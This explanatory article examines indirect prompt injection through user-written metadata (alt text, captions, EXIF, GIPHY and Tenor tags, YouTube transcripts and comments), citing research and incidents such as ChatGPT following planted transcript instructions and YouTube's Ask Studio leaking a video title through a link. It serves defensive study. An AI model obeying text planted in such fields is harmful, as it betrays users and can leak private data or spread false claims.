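# Prompt injection through user-supplied metadata: alt text, map labels, transcripts, GIF tags and bookmarks

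## How does text in a metadata field reach an AI agent?

A metadata field is a text field that describes or labels an item, such as the title of a video, the name of a place on a map, the tags on a GIF or the note beside a saved link. On many services, users fill in these fields. A photo site may have one box for a description and another for alt text, a written description of the image for screen readers and for when the image does not load. This text is user-supplied, meaning that a member of the public or an account holder wrote it and the service only passes it on.

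AI agents now read these fields too. An agent is a language model that calls tools (a web search, a mail program, a map service) and acts on what they return. The model receives both its instructions and a stranger's caption as text, so a caption that contains an instruction can change what the agent does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

### What goes into the model

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The developer writes a system prompt containing rules and a list of available tools, and the user adds a request. The agent program sends both to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a tool call. If it outputs a call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the existing text, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the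 model gives a final answer. The context is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output.

The data a service returns is called the tool result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the application sends this data back in a separate block, with an identifier that links it to the model's request. The block usually contains named fields with values. For a photo, these might be a file number, an upload date, a width in pixels and a description. The service's software generates the first three, while the description is text that a stranger typed.

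A connector is the software that calls a service for the agent and decides which returned fields enter the context. Connectors often follow the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), an open standard for linking language-model applications to outside data and tools. The protocol gives a tool result a free-text part and a structured part, but does not specify which of them an agent program forwards to the model. *MCP tool results · field-visibility survey*, an undated reading of source code, compares 19 open-source implementations. Ten forward only the free text. Four forward the structured part and drop the free text when both are present. Four forward both, so the same data can enter the context twice, and one more does so whenever both parts have content. Whether a stranger's text reaches the model can therefore depend on which agent program the user installed.

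### Where the idea comes from

The direct form of the attack came first. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* gives 3 May 2022 as the day the company reported the weakness to OpenAI. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples of GPT-3 abandoning a translation task because the text to be translated contained a different instruction. Willison, a software developer, pointed to the practice of building programs on GPT-3 by joining the developer's words and the user's words into one string.

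In those cases the person typing was the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party and the user is innocent. The attacker plants text, called the payload, that the model reads during a task and that changes what the model does.

Greshake and colleagues attacked a mock assistant they had built with search, mail and memory tools, as well as Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in a page's HTML comments, which browsers do not display, and Bing Chat followed them. Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed a known kind of forbidden prompt, but similar text in a web page did not trigger this cutoff. The injected instructions usually kept influencing Bing Chat for the rest of the conversation.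 Willison, in *Compromising LLMs*, called the paper the most thorough review of prompt injection he had seen. The paper demonstrates attacks on models from early 2023 but does not report success rates. Its attack on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot was much less effective in larger programs.

### A photo and the word "heron"

In a harmless, invented example, someone uploads a photo of a red bicycle to a photo service and writes in the description field that the reader should end every answer with the word "heron". The form accepts the sentence because the field takes free text. The form's designer could have prevented this by offering a menu of fixed labels instead, but blind visitors would then get very poor descriptions.

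The service stores the photo and its text. Platform moderation, the checks a service runs on what its users submit, would happen at this point. But the sentence contains no abuse, advertising or links, so a moderator who has never thought about agents has little reason to delete it.

A week later, a woman asks her agent to find a picture of a bicycle for her cycling club's newsletter. The agent calls the photo search service, which returns twenty results, including the red bicycle, each with its number, date, width and description. The service could leave descriptions out of what it sends to other software, or attach provenance, a record of who wrote a piece of text and how it arrived. If it does neither, the agent receives the stranger's sentence alongside the upload date, with only a field name to distinguish it.

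The connector then copies the results into the agent's context. The connector's developer has more options than anyone else along the way and can drop the description, keep it but label it as the words of an unknown uploader, or check it first. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises builders to deliver third-party content only inside tool results, to state what the content is and where it came from, and to screen raw tool output with a small classifier before the main model receives it. Dropping the field is the surest of these measures but loses the most useful information, because the agent may need the descriptions to choose among twenty bicycle results.

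Finally, the model reads all of this text. If it treats the injected sentence as part of the photo description, the user gets her picture and an ordinary reply. If it treats the sentence as a request, the reply ends in "heron". The model's developer could have made the second outcome less likely, but not impossible. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results with scepticism. The user is the last person who could catch the injection. She would notice "heron" at the end of a message about bicycles, but she might have nothing to notice if the payload were an instruction to make an extra tool call and not mention it.

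### Why the model has no firm boundary

An agent program gives the model instructions (the system prompt and the user's request) and data (whatever the tools return). Ideally, the model would follow the instructions and only consult the data. In practice, it receives both as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and computes which token is likely to come next.

Now let *a* be the heron sentence, and let a plus sign mean that someone has inserted it. In a slightly simplified form, Choi and colleagues define a successful instruction attack by a near-equality:

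LLM(*I*, *D* + *a*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *a*, *D*)

With the sentence in the photo's description, the model produces almost the same output as if the user had typed the sentence herself.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) turned the same comparison into a measurement in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They put a small extra task once in the instructions and once in the data, and checked the output for a "witness", a word that almost never appears unless the model carried out the task. One task asks what people call a group of crows, and its witness is "murder". "Heron" works as a witness for a photo of a bicycle, but would work badly for a photo of a marsh, because a model might mention a heron anyway.

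Their score takes the cases where the witness appears when the task is in *I*, and measures the share of those where it does not appear when the task is in *D*. Suppose the witness appears in 90 of 100 test cases when the task is in the user's request, and in 18 of those 90 it also appears when the task is in the data. The score is 72/90, or 0.8. A model that never carried out instructions found in data would score 1, and one that treated *I* and *D* alike would score 0. None of the models they tested separated the two well. Those models are now old, but the measure still works on new ones.

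Databases had a related weakness called SQL injection. An attacker typed a database command into a field such as a name box, and a careless program pasted it into its own command and ran it. The fix was to send the database the command and the user's value separately, so that it never interprets the value as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison can mislead engineers, because a database can enforce a real distinction between commands and values, while for a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". If he is right, prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

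Developers use tags to mark which parts of the sequence come from the system prompt, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that these tags affect how a model internally represents the source of a text less than the text's style does. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to recognise which tag a piece of text was under. Then they put a whole gardening conversation inside the user's tag and ran it through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes assigned an average probability of 85 percent to reasoning and only 2 percent to user text. This suggests that a photo description worded like a user's request is more dangerous than one worded like a caption, though the test involved no metadata.

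*ASIDE* (2025) argues that naive fine-tuning of a standard model does not enforce a separation between instructions and data. It proposes changing the architecture so that a token gets a different numerical representation depending on which of the two it belongs to. Someone still has to sort the text correctly beforehand, which is easy for a photo description because the connector can identify the service it came from.

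### Obedience, false belief and forged records

An agent that writes "heron" has obeyed a planted instruction, and most research on agent security concerns this harm. Real payloads contain instructions to do more than write a word. David C describes a CV with hidden text that instructs a recruiter's system to approve the candidate.

Planted text can also do damage without giving instructions. Suppose the description falsely claims that the red bicycle won a famous race in 1903. The agent treats the claim as true and repeats it, and the cycling club prints it. Perfectly separating *I* from *D* would not have helped, because the model used the description as information, as the user wanted. Greshake and colleagues warned that an assistant's confident tone may lead people to accept such claims. Planted text can also mix instructions with falsehoods. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026),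 in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found text across the pages of one website that directs AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to distrust all others.

A third possibility is that the model takes a stranger's text for a record made by the service. Choi and colleagues split *D* into a trusted part *T*, which the tool or service generates (a sender's address, a file number), and an untrusted part *U*, which outsiders can write. In one of their examples the body of an email imitates the layout of the mail tool's own output, and the model sees a second email from a different sender where only one email exists. On the photo service a description might imitate an extra field in which the service confirms that the picture is free to use. In symbols:

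LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *a*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *a*, *U*))

Here *I* does not change. The agent continues the user's task but relies on what a stranger wrote as if the service had written it, so defences that look only for instructions tend to miss this kind of attack.

JSON, a common format for named fields, encloses each text value in quotation marks and puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside the value. A program that parses JSON can therefore tell where each value ends, but Choi and colleagues found that language models may mistake a quotation mark inside the value for the one that closes it. All six models they tested did so in a sizeable share of trials. Anthropic recommends JSON for untrusted text and describes the resulting separation as unambiguous, which is true for a parser. Willison's 2022 post describes an earlier JSON-style workaround from Goodside and reports that another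 person got past it.

### Hidden from whom?

People who write about payloads often call them hidden, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Some mean that the text doesn't appear on the user's screen. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the planted instructions in their collection were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. That figure is a poor guide to what strangers put into photo descriptions, because site operators rather than visitors had written most of the instructions in the team's main sample of the public web. When someone uses an agent, a payload can go unseen even if the page displays it. The bicycle's description may be visible on the photo service's site, but the woman with the newsletter sees only her agent's reply.

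Text can also get past the platform's moderators, who may check only the picture or may read the text and find that it breaks no rule. If the moderator is a language model, an attacker can write instructions to it. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement whose page source contained text urging an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of such text working on a deployed reviewer.

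An input filter on the agent's side looks for planted instructions before text reaches the model. A filter that examines only what the user types doesn't check a photo's description. Bing Chat had a similar gap in 2023. Anthropic runs its own classifiers on the screenshots its computer-use tool takes, but advises builders to screen the results of other tools themselves.

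## What can image descriptions, captions and GIF tags carry?

The bicycle photo had one text field, its description. Pictures online often have several more: alt text, a caption beside the image, data inside the image file and, in GIF libraries, a title and tags. Different people write these fields, and some of the text never reaches the model.

### Alt text

Screen readers, which use alt text, turn what is on a screen into speech or braille, as the American Foundation for the Blind explains in *Social Media and Alt Text*. If an image has no alt text, the screen reader often just announces "image", according to *How to make GIFs to accessibility standards with AX GIF plugin*, a guide from the British disability charity Scope. Alt text also helps people who can't load the image on a poor connection, want to translate a post, or search posts by keyword, as Roselli (2016) noted in *We Know You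 Have Alt Text, Twitter*.

On a social network, the person who posts the image usually writes the alt text. Some platforms fill it in automatically and let the person edit it before posting, according to *How to Write Alt Text for GIFs*, a guide on an accessibility blog. Young's *Making Memes Accessible for People With Visual Impairments* describes software, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, that recognises a meme and adds a prewritten description. In an online shop, the merchant normally writes the alt text, which on a marketplace can be any seller with an account. On a wiki, the editor who places the picture on the page writes it and later editors can change it, so the photographer may have had no part in the wording.

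An agent can meet this text in three places:

- **The page source.** In a web page's HTML code, alt text is an attribute of the image. An agent that downloads the page receives it along with everything else, unless the agent program converts the page to plain text first and drops the images.
- **The accessibility tree.** This is the structured summary of a page that browsers build for screen readers and that many web agents read. The browser uses the alt text as the image's name. If the image is also a link, the alt text normally becomes the name of the link as well. On a marketplace where each product photo links to its listing, a seller's words can therefore become the label of something the agent may click.
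- **A service record.** The agent calls a photo or social service and gets the alt text back as a named field in a tool result, without opening a page. The bicycle's description arrived in this way.

An agent that works only from screenshots usually misses alt text, because the browser displays it only when the picture fails to load. Most human visitors miss it for the same reason, although X and Bluesky have an ALT button that shows it to anyone. An instruction planted there can therefore stay up for a long time before anybody complains. However, few of the planted instructions that researchers have collected from live pages were in alt text.

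### Captions and data inside the file

A caption is visible text next to an image. Agents can read captions in the same three places as alt text, and in screenshots too. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) lists product listings, news archives and scientific image databases as places where the operator may control the pictures while many people can edit the text. In a news archive, for example, staff or volunteers often write the captions. People who view the page are more likely to notice a false or odd caption than false or odd alt text, but in an archive of millions of pictures, a caption may have no human readers before an agent retrieves it.

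EXIF is a standard for storing data inside an image file. Cameras use it to record the date, the exposure and often the location. It also has free-text fields for a description, the author's name and a comment, which anyone with the file can change using free software. Many social networks delete most of this data from uploaded pictures, but a file that arrives by email or from an ordinary website may still contain all of it.

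Whether EXIF text reaches the model depends on how the agent handles the file. Sending the image directly to Claude does not pass the text along, because Claude "does not parse or receive any metadata" from an image, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to sending it pictures. The model gets only the picture, cut into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. If someone wrote the heron sentence in the EXIF comment of the bicycle photo and the woman with the newsletter attached that photo to her request, Claude would never see the sentence. It could read the same sentence painted on the bicycle's frame, because that would be part of the picture. The guide covers only Claude, so a developer who uses another company's model would have to check with that company.

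EXIF text can still enter an agent's context as text. For example, a developer might give an agent a tool that reads file properties so that it can sort holiday photos by date. If the tool returns every field, any comment stored in the file enters the context along with the date. Some publishing software also copies the description stored in an uploaded picture into the site's caption field, where it becomes an ordinary caption.

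The text matters more for animated GIFs, because Claude accepts GIF files but uses only the first frame, as Anthropic notes in the same guide. An agent choosing a GIF of someone blowing out candles may see only a person standing behind a cake, and has to learn what happens next from the title, description or tags.

### What GIF libraries return

GIPHY and Tenor are large libraries of GIFs that many messaging apps have built into their keyboards. A program that searches such a library receives a record for each GIF, with the addresses of the image files and some text.

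GIPHY's *The GIF Object* lists the fields in a GIF's public record, which include a title, alt text, the username of the account that posted the GIF, other data about that user, and the address of the page where the GIF was found. There is no field for tags. GIPHY stores tags, but its *Tenor Compatibility API Guide* lists them as available only to partners. The code of a GIPHY connector on Glama, a directory of software for agents, has a field for tags, with a note that a basic access key does not return them. Two people using that connector could therefore receive different amounts of text written by strangers, depending on their arrangements with GIPHY.

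Uploaders have more control over tags than over any other field. Programs that submit GIFs can set tags and a source address but no title or description, according to GIPHY's *Upload Endpoint*, and with a basic key they can submit ten GIFs a day. On the website, uploaders type the tags themselves. GIPHY allows up to 20, tells users to leave out punctuation, and excludes untagged items from keyword searches. GIPHY's *What are Suggested tags?* describes a feature that proposes more tags from its database, which the uploader can accept or ignore. GIPHY also recommends tagging catchphrases and any words spoken in the clip, so a tag can be longer than one word and a short instruction would fit.

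Some of the uploader's words may arrive in fields other than the tags field. A sample record in the documentation of giphpy, a Python library for GIPHY, has the title "Nose GIF by SpongeBob SquarePants", which includes the channel's name. The record's web address contains the words "spongebob squarepants squidward nose", which look very much like tags joined by hyphens. If GIPHY generally builds titles and addresses this way, a connector that never receives the tags field can still pass on channel names and tags. One sample is weak evidence for that, but a developer could check in a few minutes by uploading a test GIF.

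When GIPHY introduced alt text, Engadget's *Giphy is adding alt text to make GIFs more accessible* reported that writers at Scribely, an accessibility firm, would write the descriptions. According to GIPHY's *Integration Overview*, only the most popular items have alt text for now, but the company plans to cover more of the library. Alt text is therefore one of the hardest GIPHY fields for a stranger to write to, whereas any account holder can fill it in on X, so a connector's developer cannot tell from a field's name who wrote the text in it.

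An attacker would also have to get the GIF in front of an agent, which is a further obstacle. GIPHY makes uploads eligible for its search engine and API when they come from "upgraded" channels, which users must apply for. It shows some content from other accounts, such as stickers made in its mobile apps, only to people who search for the account's username. So an attacker would need either an upgraded channel or a victim whose agent searches for the attacker's username.

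Tenor was more open with its tags. Google's *Response objects and errors* lists a title, a text description and an array of tags in each record, and recommends using the description for accessibility features. The record didn't include the uploader's name, so an agent could not have traced the text to an account. Google's *Account Management*, a help page for Tenor users, explains that account holders upload and tag their own content and supply a large part of the library. It doesn't mention a field for a title or description. Google also offered richer tag data to selected partners, preferably those with tens of millions of daily users, under its *Advanced API controls*.

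Google closed Tenor's programming interface to outside developers on 30 June 2026, having refused new sign-ups since January (Schoon, 2026, *Google pulls the plug on Tenor API, killing GIF pickers*). Tenor still works on its own website and in Google's apps, such as the Gboard keyboard. GIPHY still offers its interface to developers. A new key allows 100 calls an hour, and a developer who needs more has to apply and discuss a price.

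Developers can keep most of the code in an old Tenor connector because GIPHY accepts requests in Tenor's format; they need only get a new key and change the address. The reply has the same field names, but GIPHY's *The Tenor Gif Object* omits tags unless the key has special access, and GIPHY's guide gives GIPHY's own title or alt text as the nearest match for Tenor's description. Developers would therefore have to work out again which fields strangers could write. Other apps are moving to Klipy, a rival library. In January 2026, Gizchina's *WhatsApp Is Dropping Tenor and Moving GIF Searches to Klipy* (2026) reported that a test version of WhatsApp contained the switch. Uploaders also write tags on Klipy, and KLIPY's *Content Tagging Guidelines* (2026) call them direct signals to the search engine.

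Titles from GIF libraries also appear on other sites as alt text. A11y Paradise's *Making GIFs Accessible*, a second-hand summary of an academic study, reports that Twitter had added automatic alt text to 47.4 percent of a sample of GIFs on the site in June 2020. In 99.3 percent of those cases, the alt text was just the GIF's title from a library such as GIPHY. The figures are old, but they show how readers can lose track of who wrote a piece of text. An agent reading those posts would have found alt text that the person posting had not written.

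Tenor and GIPHY both check what users submit. Approval on Tenor can take up to 48 hours. GIPHY's *Community Guidelines* (2026), in force since 1 February, describe moderation by both people and machine learning, and GIPHY can delete tags, typically without informing the uploader. The rules cover many subjects, including hate, nudity, spam and misleading tags, but none mentions text addressed to AI systems. A moderator could still remove an instruction under the rule that tags must describe the content. Nobody appears to have documented a real attack on an agent through a GIF's title, description or tags.

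GIPHY also has a request parameter that lets a connector choose which fields to receive, so a connector that only needs an image address can leave out the title. However, GIPHY's integration rules forbid apps from filtering whole items out of search results.

| Field | Who writes it | Who sees it | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text on a web page | Whoever posts or places the image, sometimes software | Screen-reader users, and others through an ALT button or when the image fails to load | Yes, through the page source, accessibility tree or service record; rarely through a screenshot |
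| Caption | Uploader, staff or volunteer editors | Everyone who views the page | Yes, by all of these routes |
| EXIF text | Camera, editing software or anyone who has the file | People who open the file's properties | Not with the image in Claude's case; yes if a tool returns it as text |
| GIPHY title | Undocumented, but may include the channel's name | Visitors to giphy.com | Yes, unless the connector leaves it out |
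| GIPHY alt text | Hired writers | Screen-reader users | Yes, for popular items |
| GIPHY tags | Uploader | Visitors to the GIF's page | Only with a partner's key, though the web address may repeat them |
| GIPHY username | Account holder | Visitors to giphy.com | Yes, unless the connector leaves it out |
| Tenor tags | Uploader | Visitors to tenor.com | Not through the public interface since 30 June 2026 |

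### An experiment with false captions

Edemacu and Shokri tested what a stranger can achieve by changing only captions. They targeted retrieval-augmented generation systems, which search a collection for items relevant to a question and put the best ones into the model's context before it answers. The collection consisted of captioned images. For each question, the researchers added one caption that gave a plausible wrong answer.

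In one example, the question is what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing. The system retrieves a planted caption that falsely describes them as studs, and the model answers "studs".

A false caption has to pass two stages to succeed. The retriever, the part that does the searching, must rank it near the top, and the generator, the model that writes the answer, must then believe it. For the ranking, the paper assumes a score that combines the picture and its text:

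score = *w* × sim(question, image) + (1 − *w*) × sim(question, caption)

The retriever converts the question, the image and the caption into lists of numbers, and "sim" measures how similar two of these lists are. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the image counts.

In an invented example, *w* is 0.5 and someone asks about red bicycles. A photo has a similarity of 0.30 to the question and its caption has a similarity of 0.60, so the score is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45. A stranger then rewrites the caption, raising its similarity to 0.80. The unchanged photo still contributes 0.15, but the score rises to 0.55. A competing photo with an accurate caption and a score of 0.50 would rank above this one before the rewrite and below it afterward.

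The caption would have no effect on the ranking at a weight of 1 and would alone determine it at a weight of 0. The paper does not state which weight the experiments used, so it is hard to judge how much a system's designer would gain by giving the image more weight.

The questions came from two public test sets, 230 from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA. The team tried four retrievers with two generators, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The retriever returned only its top result for MultimodalQA and its top two for WebQA. An attack counted as successful if the model's final answer appeared word for word in the planted caption.

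| Questions | Retriever | Finds the right image before the attack | Picks the planted caption | Success with BLIP-2 | Success with LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA | FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| MultimodalQA | OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA | SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA | CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
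| WebQA | FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA | SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

The success rate of up to 91 percent in the abstract comes from combining SigLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA. The retriever found the right image for only 15 percent of those questions before the attack, so the planted caption had little competition. With the three retrievers that worked reasonably well on MultimodalQA, the attack succeeded 37 to 53 percent of the time. On WebQA, the highest success rate was 66.7 percent, with OpenCLIP, which had been the best retriever at finding the right images.

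Even these lower numbers probably overstate the effect. In the last row of the table, SigLIP picked the planted caption for 11 percent of the questions, yet the attack was counted as successful for about 25 percent. A caption that never reached the model cannot have changed its answer, so some short answers, such as colours, probably matched a word in the planted caption by coincidence. Edemacu and Shokri call their measure conservative because it ignores vaguer kinds of influence, but they do not report how often answers would match the planted caption without an attack.

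Accuracy loss is a better measure of the harm than the attack's success rate. With CLIP and LLaVA on MultimodalQA, the success rate was 40 percent, but accuracy fell by 18 points, from 59.6 to 41.3 percent. Much of the difference must come from questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. Across all combinations, accuracy fell by 12 to 27 points on MultimodalQA and by 4 to 33 on WebQA. One false caption per question therefore did serious damage in most of the systems, though less than the success rates suggest.

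Two defences helped little. The researchers reworded the questions, in case the false captions worked only with the original phrasing, and the attack's success rate with CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA fell from 50.0 to 48.5 percent. They also tested whether false captions matched their images less well than genuine ones, but the two scored almost the same. That makes sense for the earrings, because a caption that names the right singer and gets one detail wrong still describes the picture quite well. A filter strict enough to reject it would also reject many genuine captions.

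Edemacu and Shokri assume the attacker knows nothing about the retriever or the generator, but their attacker had an advantage that a real one might lack. Each false caption was a response to a particular question whose correct answer was known in advance. Someone who plants text on a live service has to guess what people will ask, which may be easy for a popular product and very hard for a photo in an archive. Rewording the questions addresses only part of this problem, since a reworded question is still about the same fact.

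BLIP-2 and LLaVA both date from 2023 and are small by the standards of the models that run agents today. A stronger model might reject the caption based on the singer's ears. LLaVA gave the planted answer less often than BLIP-2 in every row of the table, so the choice of generator affects the result. But better image recognition would not help with a false claim about when someone took a photo or who owns the rights to it, because the picture contains nothing to check it against.

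All the planted captions contained false facts, and none contained an instruction. The systems also had no tools to call, so the experiment does not measure how often an agent would obey an instruction in a caption. A caption with an instruction would still have to rank high enough to reach the context before it could have any effect. Adding the instruction might make the caption less similar to the question and lower its rank, but Edemacu and Shokri did not test this.

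## What can a video's transcript, title and comments carry?

An hour of speech produces a transcript of roughly 9,000 words, far more than the few lines of text that usually come with a picture. Agents often read the transcript because that takes much less computation than processing the video. On video sites, "captions" are the timed text of what people say, and a transcript is the same text read straight through. The video's owner normally writes the title and description, while anyone with an account may be able to add a comment.

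### Where a transcript comes from

The owner of a YouTube channel can upload a caption file, supply a transcript for YouTube to match to the audio, or type captions while watching the video, according to Google's *Add subtitles and captions*. A caption file is a list of lines with a time for each. Google explains in its developer reference that these times determine when each line appears, unless the owner asked YouTube to synchronise the text.

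A caption file can therefore contain text that nobody speaks. Suppose a cycling channel uploads a video about mending a puncture, and its caption file has the heron sentence after the last spoken line. An agent that summarises the transcript reads that sentence along with the repair advice. YouTube could compare the file with the audio, but a strict comparison would also reject legitimate unspoken text, such as the "[applause]" and "[thunder]" notes that Google asks owners to add for deaf viewers.

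Viewers can turn captions on and off with the CC icon in the player, as *How to use video captions on YouTube*, by the British hearing-loss charity RNID, explains. Someone who leaves them off can watch the whole puncture video without seeing the heron sentence. The owner may not have seen it either, because channels can give other people a subtitle-editor role. *Exploiting YouTube's Permission Model* (prakhar0x01, 2025) describes a flaw that let these editors see private videos, but they can add text to captions without exploiting any flaw, because the role is meant for that.

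YouTube also generates captions by speech recognition and publishes them automatically, according to Google's *Use automatic captioning*. An instruction appears in these captions only if somebody says it aloud, so viewers can hear it too. The speaker could be the video's owner, an interviewed guest or a caller on a recorded show. By default, YouTube replaces potentially inappropriate words in automatic captions with a blank in brackets, but this would not affect a politely worded instruction and does not apply to captions the owner has edited.

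Outside services are the third source, although they only fetch existing text. According to Google's *Captions*, YouTube's official interface lets a program download captions only if its user has permission to edit the video, so an agent that summarises other people's videos needs another route. Many developers use a free Python library, described in PyPI's *YouTube Transcript API*, that relies on an undocumented part of YouTube's interface. MCP Market's *YouTube Transcript*, an entry in a directory of tools for agents, offers the same library, and companies such as TranscriptAPI sell a similar service.

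The library's default settings affect how much of the text an attacker can control. If a video has both a manual and an automatic transcript in the requested language, the library picks the manual one. That is sensible for accuracy, but it gives the agent the version where the video's owner can write anything. The library also requests English by default, so on a German video an agent may read a track that few viewers open.

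A developer can request only automatic transcripts, but these contain more errors and some videos don't have them. The library's "is_generated" field records whether YouTube generated a transcript. But its raw-data export contains only the text, start time and duration of each line, so a connector that passes on this export loses the library's only information about the transcript's origin.

### The Genie in the transcript

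In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger added instructions to the end of the transcript of one of his own videos, a 30-second promotional clip. They asked the model to print a set phrase and act as a genie who tells jokes. He then had ChatGPT summarise the video through a plugin, an add-on that let ChatGPT call an outside service. *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, shows ChatGPT following the instructions. He also tried Google's Bard, but it could not load the transcript and made up content instead, so that attempt did not test whether Bard would follow them.

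In *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, a short note on Rehberger's post, Willison identified the plugin as VoxScript and called the attack the first he had seen in the wild against a ChatGPT plugin. However, Rehberger was demonstrating the attack on his own session.

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* describes how the site's editor, Avram Piltch, independently repeated the test. With Rehberger's clip, ChatGPT added a joke to the summary about 20 percent of the time, but rarely introduced itself as a genie and never printed the phrase. Piltch then edited the transcripts of his own site's videos. ChatGPT added a joke to its summary of a graphics card unboxing and ended its summary of a 2015 laptop preview with lyrics from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up".

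Piltch also tried and failed to get ChatGPT to print specific text, use emojis, tell a particular kind of joke or skip the summary. When a second plugin, Video Insights, read the same transcripts, ChatGPT did not follow any of the planted instructions. Piltch suggested that Video Insights might have better security, but a difference in how the two plugins shortened or arranged the transcripts could also explain the result.

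He gave no exact number of trials, so the 20 percent is a rough estimate. A rate like that still matters if many people summarise the same video, though the harm in this case would have been limited to a bad joke. If the model independently had a one in five chance of following the planted text each time, the chance that it did so in at least one of ten summaries would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

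The original set-up no longer exists because OpenAI has retired ChatGPT plugins. Users could not start conversations with plugins after 19 March 2024 and could continue old ones only until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, now opens with a note that they are deprecated. The software company DragApp reports in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* that custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs replaced them, and that OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol and launched connectors in 2025. Agents can therefore still fetch transcripts by newer means.

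Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the transcript test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Piltch's figure is a poor guide to current models, which have had three more years of training against such attacks. But related attacks kept working for some time. In 2024, for example, Rehberger reported on Embrace the Red that instructions shown in a video's frames could make Google AI Studio, a tool for trying out Google's models, send data to an outside server. Google fixed that leak, but an agent that watches a video without reading the transcript can still encounter planted instructions in the frames.

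The other case, described in Figueroa's *Phishing For Gemini* (2025), involved an email with invisible text, such as white letters on a white background. When the recipient asked Gemini, Google's assistant, to summarise the email, the summary ended with a false security warning that seemed to come from Google. Figueroa wrote in July 2025 that the technique still worked even though Google had published mitigations. Emails and transcripts both put a stranger's text into a summary, but an attack's success through one doesn't show how well it would work through the other on the same model.

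### Titles and descriptions

VoxScript read video descriptions as well as transcripts. YouTube allows up to 5,000 characters in a description and 100 in a title, so the heron sentence would fit in either. An agent is more likely to read a title than a description or transcript, because a video search returns titles from many channels and the agent reads them before choosing a video. But viewers see titles too, and one containing instructions for software would look odd. No published test seems to have tried an injection in a title or a description alone.

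YouTube's own search may bring more of this text to people who never open the video. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *YouTube's new search feature takes a page from Google Search* that, in October 2026, YouTube was running a limited US test of AI answers at the top of desktop search results. The answers combine written advice with timestamped moments from relevant videos. If the software finds those moments through transcripts, the text in a channel's caption file could affect the answer someone gets when they search for help with a puncture.

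### A comment in Ask Studio

Ask Studio is an assistant inside YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their channels. It can summarise comments, analyse a channel's performance and suggest video ideas. Google's *Learn about Ask Studio in YouTube Studio* says the assistant's models use "your channel data and trusted YouTube resources". The channel data includes comments written by strangers.

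In May 2026 a security researcher described what happened when one of those comments contained an instruction. The account in javoriuski (2026), in *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos*, has these steps:

1. A stranger leaves a comment on a creator's video. The comment claims to come from YouTube's support staff and asks for an official-looking notice at the top of any summary.
2. The creator opens the comments page in YouTube Studio and clicks one of the questions that YouTube suggests there.
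3. YouTube's software gives the comments to the model.
4. The answer begins with the notice, in the assistant's own voice, with nothing to connect it to the comment.

The attack does not require the creator to type a question or suspect the comments. Even a creator who reads every new comment might miss the malicious one, because an attacker could post a friendly remark and edit it later. According to javoriuski, YouTube does not notify the creator again after an edit.

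A notice from YouTube would seem normal in Ask Studio, because Google's help page invites creators to use the tool to check monetisation appeals and policy strikes and to reach a human support agent. Further down the page, Google says the tool is not intended to act as support.

The researcher then changed the comment so that the notice included a link to a server he controlled. He also added an instruction for the model to put the title of one of the channel's videos into the link's address. A web server receives the full address that a visitor requests, so his server received the title when the creator clicked the link.

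Ask Studio can work with draft, private and unlisted videos, so creators can get feedback before publishing. A private title can reveal an unannounced product or a personal matter. However, the comment asked for the title of any video on the channel, and the post does not state that the title he received belonged to a private video. Despite its headline, the post also reports no leak of the videos themselves. Given what the assistant can access, it is reasonable to infer that private titles are at risk, and the demonstration supports that inference but does not quite prove it.

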